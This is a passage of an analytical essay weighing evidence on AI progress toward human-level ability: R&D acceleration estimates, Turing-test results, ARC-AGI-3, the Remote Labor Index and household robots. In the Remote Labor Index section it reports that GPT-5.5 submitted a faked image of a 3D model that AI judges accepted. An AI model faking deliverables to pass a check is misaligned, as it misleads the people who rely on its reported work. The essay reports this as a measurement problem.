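OpenAI's use of agents grew much faster than its models improved. Each researcher's agents did 11 times as much work in October as in May. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that OpenAI's internal index of model capability had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The research group Epoch AI had measured 14 points a year since late 2024, using a different mix of benchmarks. Much of the period OpenAI measured came before the surge in agent use, so the comparison does not rule out agents having a larger effect later.

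### Whether research is going faster

The best-designed study of AI's effect on programmers found that AI slowed them down. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether a developer could use AI on each task, according to the trial's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers expected AI to save time, but they took about 20% longer with it.

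In August 2025, METR began trying to repeat the trial with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable because many more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR thought AI was probably more helpful by then than in early 2025, but it could no longer measure the difference in the same way.

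Surveys are easier to run than trials but less reliable. In METR's survey in May 2026, the median estimates were that AI made respondents' work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, although METR's trial found a slowdown at about that time. The two groups may have done different work, but the mismatch is a reason to discount the survey.

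Another approach is to infer the effect from the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued from this that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time and research needed code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, researchers would gain only that half of their time, so the amount of code could at most double. An eightfold increase suggests that they found uses for the extra code. The argument assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful for AI-written code. Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed.

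METR later got much better access. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewed about 15 people and examined data on unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved on an index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is the estimate Mowshowitz cited. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone.

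The estimate varies with the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analyzing the data, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may have improved most, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

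Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models first appeared in 2024, so their arrival cannot fully explain a change that began in late 2025. METR itself thought causes other than AI had played a large role at the start.

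Anthropic employees gave far higher estimates. In informal polls, those who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, the company might be moving only twice as fast, because a researcher who finishes a task in a twelfth of the time may still have to wait for an experiment.

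METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi took METR's report to mean that progress was several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

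A doubled pace of research does not by itself mean that human-level AI is near. If 40 years of work remained at the old pace, 20 years would remain at the new one. The remaining time is short only if little work was left when the pace doubled, or if the pace keeps rising.

### An event or a rising share

OpenAI set a deadline for its research intern milestone, but its definition did not say how often the system had to succeed. A month after OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal, its agents completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. That result is compatible with the announcement because the definition allows for human direction, but another company could have concluded from the same record that it did not yet have an intern. OpenAI's description of the automated researcher it wants by March 2028 also lacks a success rate.

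Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, according to company figures reported by Infobae. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. According to Zvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data and projected near-full automation by the end of 2027. His projection assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the ones Claude already leads, and OpenAI's uneven success rates make that assumption doubtful.

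Anthropic's thresholds have not produced an agreed date either. Mowshowitz disputed the November decision about Mythos 5.2. In the same month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had already crossed an early warning threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings on acceleration that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra had expected a similar problem with self-sufficient AI, with a period when nobody would be sure how replaceable the last human workers were.

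METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. Full automation would be easier to recognize, but someone who waited for it would miss much of the warning.

A gradual rise in the share of research tasks that AI does can still change the pace of research abruptly. If research needs all its parts in fixed proportions, automating the first 50% of tasks doubles its speed, and so does going from 90% to 95%, though that second step adds only 5% of the tasks. The pace of research is therefore a better sign to watch than the share of tasks, but outsiders cannot measure it without a company's private data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic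 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup could show other developers how to go faster.

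## Whether success on one test carries over to other human abilities

Anyone can see the result of a public test, unlike the pace of research inside a company. But a pass is a sign of human-level AI only if a machine with the abilities the test requires also has the other abilities people have. Machines have now passed versions of the tests that Tim Finin, Hector Levesque and Shane Legg named to Kruel, so we can examine what else those machines could and could not do.

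### Five minutes of conversation

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported the first pass of a standard three-party test. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people who take part in online studies for pay, and the analysis covered 1,023 rounds of the test.

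The AI systems were three language models and ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. In some games the language model received little more than some background, such as recent news, and an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human. In others it also received a persona, a description of a character to play.

| System | Persona | Games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
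|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, when given a persona, to be the human over a real person almost three times out of four. If they could not tell the difference, they would have chosen the machine half the time.

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to address Hayes and Ford's concern that judges may find no difference because they asked the wrong questions. The judges picked the person over ELIZA in 77% of games, so they could detect a crude machine, but this keyword program from the 1960s still won the rest. According to Jones and Bergen, many of the people it fooled thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

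The persona was a 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture. The prompt told the model to use some slang, leave off final periods, keep most replies under five words and not pretend to know much about the world. The software also delayed each reply to imitate typing. Prompts mattered even more in an earlier test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), where GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on its instructions.

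Jones and Bergen argued that it makes no difference whether the credit goes to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt, because developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. That is a good answer to the question of whether a machine can pass, but it is less helpful for Kruel's question, because the prompt worked partly by making the model hide what it knew. Hayes and Ford had predicted that the test would reward this kind of concealment.

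The interrogators also rarely asked hard questions. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's sample questions did, in only 12%. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, and measures intelligence only indirectly. They did not think simple tricks could explain the whole result, since the machine had to seem more human than an actual person in each game. But when nobody asks a hard question, a casual, unpunctuated reply such as "idk lol" may be enough to achieve that.

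Whether GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test depends on which rules are used. Turing predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. Interrogators were right in 64% of GPT-4.5's games even when it had no persona, so it met that prediction. But *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the 70% figure was not Turing's criterion for passing.

The bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor has far stricter rules than Jones and Bergen's test, requiring two-hour interviews and three human rivals. Jones and Bergen left longer conversations and expert judges to future work. Experts might do better than the interrogators in this test. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or typed a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, but few of them tried either.

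Later researchers have mostly changed the setting:

- *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a three-party test in Finland, and asks whether the same model would pass in other social worlds. This format has only one human rival, so it cannot meet the Kurzweil and Kapor rules either.
- *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) puts several people and several AIs in one test, because the classic form captures only a narrow part of natural conversation.
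- *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gives 557 of Jones and Bergen's longer pairs of conversations to language models and asks them to find the human.

Finin wanted a test that was open-ended and well constructed. Jones and Bergen's test was open-ended, since interrogators could raise any subject, and it was a careful experiment. If "well constructed" also means that the judges ask tough questions for a long time, no machine has yet reached Finin's milestone in these tests.

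### Reading, and Levesque's pronouns

Levesque named reading comprehension at the level of a 10-year-old as a milestone, and he also designed the best-known test of whether a machine uses everyday knowledge when it reads. The test uses pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. The words are otherwise identical, so a program that relies only on which words tend to appear together should get one of the two wrong.

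Good schemas are hard to write because a program can often solve them by word association. In "The ambulance overtook the tractor because it was fast", it can connect "fast" with "ambulance" without understanding overtaking. Language models reached about 90% on Levesque's schemas in 2019, and work published that year suggested that such shortcuts had helped. Sakaguchi and colleagues' *WinoGrande* (2019) collected about 44,000 similar problems and removed those a program could solve by word association. People scored 94% on the new set, and the best model scored 79%. After training on the new set, the same kind of model scored 90% on the original schemas.

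In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba narrowly beat the human score on a widely used reading comprehension test in which the answer to each question is a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had already shown that such systems could score well without understanding the text. They added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not change the answer, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Many had apparently learned to find the sentence that best matched the question and take a phrase of the right type from it.

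These shortcuts are now mostly of historical interest. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, and models have improved a great deal since. Current models can also use what they read to carry out a task. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, gives an example in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. When he asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business, it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to find out which parks and water projects would soon need equipment. Few 10-year-olds could do that. It is reasonable to count Levesque's milestone as reached, although nobody can say exactly when that happened.

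Paul Cohen expected a machine that reads with understanding to become vastly more productive within months at most. Language models could read most ordinary English in 2023, but more than two years later the best AI agent could still complete hardly any freelance projects. Someone who agrees with Cohen could reply that the 2023 models did not really understand what they read. That may be true, but then a reading test cannot show when a machine has the understanding Cohen had in mind.

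### Learning a game with no instructions

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 resembles Legg's milestone of learning a wide range of games from raw perception and transferring understanding between them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. It consists of small, abstract, turn-based games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. People with no preparation solved all 135 games.

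The leading models failed almost completely. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.37%. The scoring is severe, which accounts for some of the gap. On each level a model's score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, and the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that finished every level in twice as many actions as that player would score only 25%.

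The models' mistakes that spring are more informative than the scores. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's examination of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus worked out that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined these facts to see that it should line up the container before pouring. Both models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and this kind of transfer made them play worse. GPT-5.5 decided that a game about matching keys was Breakout and wasted its moves looking for a ball and a paddle.

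In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, asked how a model that can work on open problems in mathematics could solve fewer than one in ten games that most people manage. The score also depends on how many actions the model takes, so 7.8% does not necessarily mean it solved so few. A model could solve every level and still get 7.8% if it used about three and a half times as many actions as the human player. Even so, the model's strength in research mathematics had not carried over to games that people pick up in minutes.

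ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% under a setup that preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game as it discovered them, in a shorthand it made up, and used these notes to plan.

Every leading model scores very differently in the two setups. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI had complained in July that GPT-5.6 lost its reasoning after every action, and got 38.3% from the same model by preserving it. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects setups built for the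 benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. That seems right, because a person playing a game remembers the thinking behind the last move, so a model that keeps its reasoning has no unfair advantage over people.

By December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking at 81.2%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

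The best agents can therefore learn unfamiliar games, which is half of what Legg asked for, though these games are far simpler than ones with video and sound. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The other half, transfer, is harder to judge because the benchmark does not measure whether playing one game improves a model's play in the next.

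The three generations of ARC-AGI provide some evidence about transfer between tests. The first two consist of static visual puzzles. On the list of results kept by ARC Prize, a model called Inkling 2 Small got 96.5% on the first generation and 81.7% on the second in November 2026, but only 2.6% on the third. GPT-5.6 got 92.5% on the second and 7.8% on the third. Although the tests have the same designers and the same aim, a high score on the second was a poor guide to performance on the third.

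### How a machine can meet a milestone without the ability

In 1984 a publisher brought out *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of stories, poems and imaginary conversations by a computer program called Racter. If "a computer writes a published book" had been a milestone for AI, this book would have met it. But the text was grammatical nonsense, about a jackal watching a crow, for example, and readers were interested because a computer had written it. The milestone would have been meant to show that a computer could write something people want to read for its own sake, but its wording did not require that.

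Racter met the letter of a loosely worded milestone, but careful wording does not help when a machine has already seen the material. The ARC test was meant to present unfamiliar kinds of problems. Its puzzles use colored grids, which language models receive as numbers. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) reports that models used the correct color for each number although nobody had mentioned colors to them, so they must have met puzzles of this kind in training. They may still have had to reason about each new puzzle, but the kind of problem was no longer unfamiliar to them.

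Developers can also tailor a system to one test. Researchers working with the foundation and Duke University hand-built a control program for one ARC-AGI-3 game, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% using it. On a game they had not prepared for, the model scored 0% with the same program. Faisal mentions a more extreme case, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.7% on a public ranking for ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would expect a model that small to hold a conversation or do a day's work. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the contestants in the Turing test, is more than 5,000 times as large.

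In each of these cases, a pass becomes weaker evidence of broad ability. Suppose that one system in ten has the broad ability a test is meant to detect, and that every one of them passes. If only 1% of the others pass by using a shortcut, then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01), or about 92%, of the systems that pass have the ability. If 30% of the others do, the figure falls to 27%. The drop comes entirely from the larger share of systems that pass without the ability, and that share tends to rise once a test becomes famous and companies compete on it.

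GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, according to Scientific American. The result illustrates Ernest Davis's point that tests for people leave out many abilities that human test-takers can be assumed to have. The bar exam does not check whether a candidate can keep track of a case for months, because people who can learn that much law can usually do that too.

### Whole jobs

One way around the problem is to test AI on the work itself. The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis, game development and animation. They represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and must deliver the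 finished product, which human judges compare with the freelancer's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the score as the share of projects on which the agent's product is at least as good.

In March 2025, Jones and Bergen published their result that models could pass for people in a short conversation. Seven months later, the best of the agents built on leading models completed 2.5% of the paid projects it was tested on. Together, these results are the clearest evidence available against the first premise of the argument for a decisive test, that no machine can pass without a broad set of abilities.

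The score then rose from about 16% in July 2026 to 41.3% on November 10, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 holds that record, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%.

Better models account for only part of the rise. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that by July the agents worked in a loop, in which one did the project and another inspected it as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time, also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the others had $50. People who employ agents can use such methods too, so the scores fairly measure what agents can do, but their rise exaggerates how much the underlying models improved.

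The center also tried using AI judges in place of people, and they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost three. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the model and looking at its shape. An AI system can therefore pass even a test made of real jobs without doing the work, if the judge checks the results only superficially.

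Agents do best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports and collecting data. They struggle when many files have to be consistent, as in a 3D model of a house that must be right from every side, and they often fail at the programming projects. In the July results, projects that take people longer were not generally harder for the agents, so even within paid work, how difficult people find a project is a poor guide to how difficult agents will find it.

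The index leaves out physical work, conversations with the client and projects that run for months. Welingelichte Kringen notes that 41% of these projects is not 41% of all work that people do from home. The Center for AI Safety has said that the score is doubling every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. But a percentage cannot keep doubling for long, and the last projects may be the hardest.

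Epoch AI tried a smaller, stricter version of the same idea on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff had already done, then graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of many benchmark scores, so a gap that mattered a good deal to an employer did not show up in the index.

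The models fell short for reasons that most tests don't check for. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it hard for them to improve by checking themselves. The trial covers one small organization whose staff decided what counted as good enough, so it is weak evidence about work in general. But two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analyzed a data center, which suggests that the graders' standards were not impossibly high.

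Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, reached a similar view from using it and called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Mollick defined AGI modestly, as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. This definition leaves out most whole jobs, which also involve other tasks. The model designed a complete business for Mollick, with a marketing plan and prices, but when Andon Labs had it run five businesses, all five lost money.

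### Moved goalposts or poor proxies

Many people think this record shows critics refusing to admit defeat. Scientific American reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that whenever a machine acquires an ability thought to require real intelligence, people redefine intelligence to exclude that ability and dismiss it as mechanical. People stopped treating chess as a measure of thinking soon after a computer beat the world champion. GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news. A friend of the article's author argued that people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike in intelligence, and perhaps superhuman.

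The friend is probably right about 1995, but we would expect the same reaction on the other reading. In 1995 only humans could talk fluently about science, and they could also learn a job, remember last week and run a household, so people would have assumed that the machine could do these things too. When they found it could not, they would have had good reason to change their minds about what fluent conversation shows.

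Critics of a test can fairly be accused of moving the goalposts only if they accepted it beforehand and rejected it after a machine passed. Several of the best-known critics raised their objections before a machine passed. Ned Block attacked the Turing test in 1981, and Hayes and Ford did so in 1995, 30 years before GPT-4.5 passed it. Legg gave up on single tests in 2023, when no model could do anything like what he had asked for in 2011. The ARC Prize Foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and all the leading models then scored below 1%.

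The foundation replaces its tests on purpose. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and looks for tasks that people still find easy and machines do not. As long as that definition stays the same, each new test is another attempt to find the remaining gap between people and machines. The next one may be harder to defend. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas. It will be the same kind of test as before if ordinary people can pass it, but if most of them cannot, the foundation will have raised the bar above human level, and the complaint that it moves the goalposts will be justified.

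A better way to decide between the two readings is to check whether scores on a test predict success at work the test was not designed to measure. This requires comparing models from about the same time, because almost every score rose between 2025 and 2026. Three such models have results on both ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, best listed score | Remote Labor Index |
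|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 17.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 41.3% |

The best scores are all close to 100%, even though one of the models completes about twice as many projects as the others. Under the standard setup, the models rank in the same order as on the Remote Labor Index. This could be a coincidence, since three models would match that order by chance one time in six. It could also mean that deciding what to write down, which the standard setup requires, is useful in long projects. Scores on both tests for more models would show which explanation is right.

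The evidence already suggests that conversation and Winograd schemas were poor proxies for other human abilities, because machines passed those tests while they were still bad at nearly all the work the tests were supposed to represent. It is still unclear whether learning unfamiliar games is a good proxy. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon both learned such games. Claude Fable 5.2 was also far better at paid projects than any earlier model, but Gemini 4 Argon did hardly better on them than the best model of July.

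A model that does well on the existing tests might also meet Epoch's employee standard on most tasks, make money in a trial like Andon Labs's and finish nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index, without special training for any of them. If critics then asked for yet another test, the view that they are moving the goalposts would gain a lot of support. The opposite view would gain support if models reached 90% on the index but employers who gave them their own private work still found that they fell short of Epoch's standard. As with earlier tests, developers would have learned to make models do the index's kind of project and not much else.

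## Whether robots that learn in unfamiliar places are a sign

Brandon Rohrer's milestone is a robot that learns from its experience in "a complex and unstructured environment". Unlike tests of conversation, reading and unfamiliar games, it requires a machine with a body. Kruel wanted a milestone that would signal human-level AI within five years, but Rohrer thought this one would perhaps put it 20 years away. He called his answers wild guesses and did not explain the 20-year figure.

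### Three conditions

Rohrer's description combines three conditions, and each needs its own check.

The robot must learn from its own experience, meaning it must improve because of what happened when it tried something. Researchers can check this by comparing a robot that has practiced with an identical one that has not. A robot that only copies recordings of people does not meet this requirement, because it has learned from their experience.

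The environment must be complex, with many kinds of objects and chores with many steps, where an early mistake can spoil the later ones. Examiners can test whether a robot can handle such chores by giving credit only for finished ones. A robot that gets each of ten independent steps right 95% of the time will finish the chore about 60% of the time.

The environment must also be unstructured, meaning that nobody has arranged it to suit the robot. Examiners could check this by testing the robot in buildings that played no part in its training, with the owners' own furniture and belongings. They could also move things during the test. According to the Orlando television station WFTV, the harder challenge for home robots is remembering where things are and finishing a task after the surroundings change.

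Rohrer's robot has to meet all three conditions at once. A robot that improves through practice in a laboratory would not qualify, nor would one that works in a stranger's home using only what it learned beforehand.

### Why physical skill seemed revealing

In the late 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and other computer scientists noticed that computers could do well on intelligence tests but still fail at things young children can do (Fortune, 2025). This became known as Moravec's paradox.

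Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has given them elaborate brain machinery for both. Abstract reasoning is very recent by comparison. People find it easy to pick up a cup because the machinery for it is old, powerful and unconscious. Their brains did not evolve for algebra, so the trouble they have with it is little evidence of how hard it is for a machine.

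If most of what the brain does well is perception and movement, a machine that matched it at both would be most of the way to matching a human. Rohrer, a mechanical engineer by training, may have had something like this in mind.

But the age of a skill is only a rough guide to how hard it is to build. Engineers find it easier to make a robot do a backflip than climb stairs, according to Fortune (2026). During a backflip the robot only has to control its own body, but to climb stairs or pick up a glass it must keep correcting its movements by sight. Most of the difficulty comes from dealing with things that vary, which is why Rohrer's third condition matters.

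Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, turned the same idea into a test. According to *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026), he predicted in 2007 that robots would never be able to make a cup of coffee. A robot would have to work out an unfamiliar coffee machine, as a person usually can, and also find the coffee, the water and a mug. By 2015, according to Assembly Magazine, Wozniak had made this a challenge to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup.

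Gunz gives a stricter version, in which the robot must make coffee without any mistakes in three unfamiliar places as complex as an ordinary home. The median expert forecast for this is 2034, though Gunz does not name the survey. Many people would make at least one mistake and fail. Even this version leaves out Rohrer's first condition, since a robot could pass using only skills it had acquired in advance.

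### Chores in homes the robot has never seen

Developers used to test most robots of this kind in places much like the ones where they had trained. In April 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported a harder test in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025). The company took two-armed robots on wheels into three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes.

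Given camera images and an order such as "clean the bedroom", the model that controls the robot first writes down the next small job, such as picking up a pillow, and then produces the movements for it. It was trained on about 400 hours of housework by wheeled robots in about 100 homes, and on much more data of other kinds, including recordings of other robots and pictures and text from the web.

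The robots did well in all three homes, but their scores were based on the share of steps they completed. A robot that put half the dishes in the sink therefore got about 50%, though it would have got zero if only finished tasks had counted.

Another experiment, in mock homes, tested how much worse the robots did in unfamiliar surroundings. Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 places. Performance generally improved with the number of places, and the version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained in the test homes, so being in a new home made little difference for these few chores. The robots still struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were physically hard to open. Sometimes an arm blocked the view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, or a robot opened and closed the same drawer several times.

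This work meets the condition about unstructured places far better than the condition about learning, because the robots learned nothing from their time in the three homes.

### Robots that improve through practice

Seven months later the same company addressed learning directly. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a method that lets a robot improve at a task by attempting it:

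1. The robot tries the task repeatedly, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A second model studies the attempts and learns to predict how many steps remain before success.
3. That model's predictions show which actions brought success closer than expected. The software labels those actions as good and the others as bad. It always labels the expert's corrections as good.
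4. The robot's model trains on both kinds, with the labels attached, and is then told to produce good actions.

The robots practiced making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures. After training, the system made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

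This is learning from experience by the check above, since the researchers compared the robots with versions that had not practiced. But the learning was narrow, because the model practiced each kind of task separately, and it relied on people to judge every attempt. Rohrer did not require a robot to learn without help, and children get plenty of correction too, but a robot that needs a person to judge its attempts will learn little when it is alone in someone's kitchen.

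In *Where Autonomy Works*, an outside assessment for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts, and 75% with harder items such as jeans. The robots averaged about 52% on a set of tasks that included using a key.

Google DeepMind's robots showed impressive dexterity, but the results give little evidence about whether they can learn in an unfamiliar place. According to Rivière and Denain, its Gemini Robotics 1.5 system plugged cables into the front of a computer and unplugged them, and its robots kept working despite physical disturbances. Another DeepMind robot laced a shoe about four times more slowly than a person, but didn't show that it could lace a different one.

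### The best results of 2026

In April 2026 Physical Intelligence combined its two lines of work in a single model. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained the model partly on earlier robots' attempts, including failures. They labeled the attempts for speed, quality and mistakes, which let the model learn from bad attempts without imitating them. Without further practice, it roughly matched the robots that had practiced the espresso, laundry or box tasks.

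The model often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a different robot. In one case, it folded shirts with a large industrial robot, although its training data included no examples of that robot handling laundry. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who controlled the robot remotely and were also new to folding shirts with it.

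Long new tasks were harder. The robot could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used these instructions to train a version that did such tasks alone about as well as with a coach. People often learn a job from a colleague in this way, but the robot had to be retrained, and it learned more from the coach than from the results of its own actions. Ai and colleagues also admit that they cannot always tell which tasks are truly new to a model trained on so much data.

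The robot maker Figure ran a much larger trial in September. Its humanoid robot entered 30 unfamiliar homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. In a blind evaluation, the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A version that had not first trained on Figure's large collection of human behavior succeeded in 9% of attempts.

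The difference is smaller for single steps. If each chore had ten independent steps, success on each step would have risen from about 79% to 94%. The trial did not test learning, though. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* explains that Figure used a fixed version of its system for each task and did not adapt it from house to house.

Sunday Robotics came closer to a robot that learns in unfamiliar places. In July its wheeled robot, Memo, folded laundry with 99.1% success in homes it had never entered, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026). A fleet of robots learns from its mistakes on the company's premises rather than in those homes, but the improvement carries over to homes almost completely. By the company's own standard, folding laundry was Memo's first fully reliable skill.

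Memo was still learning to make coffee. Other robots already could. The University of Edinburgh (2025) announced one in March that made coffee in a busy kitchen. Physical Intelligence's robots made espresso for hours, but they had practiced the task first. None of these robots has walked into a stranger's kitchen and made coffee with whatever was there, so Wozniak's test is still unmet.

An independent test from November 2026 comes closest to the design Rohrer's milestone calls for, although it was run in simulation. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced a task in five different scenes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

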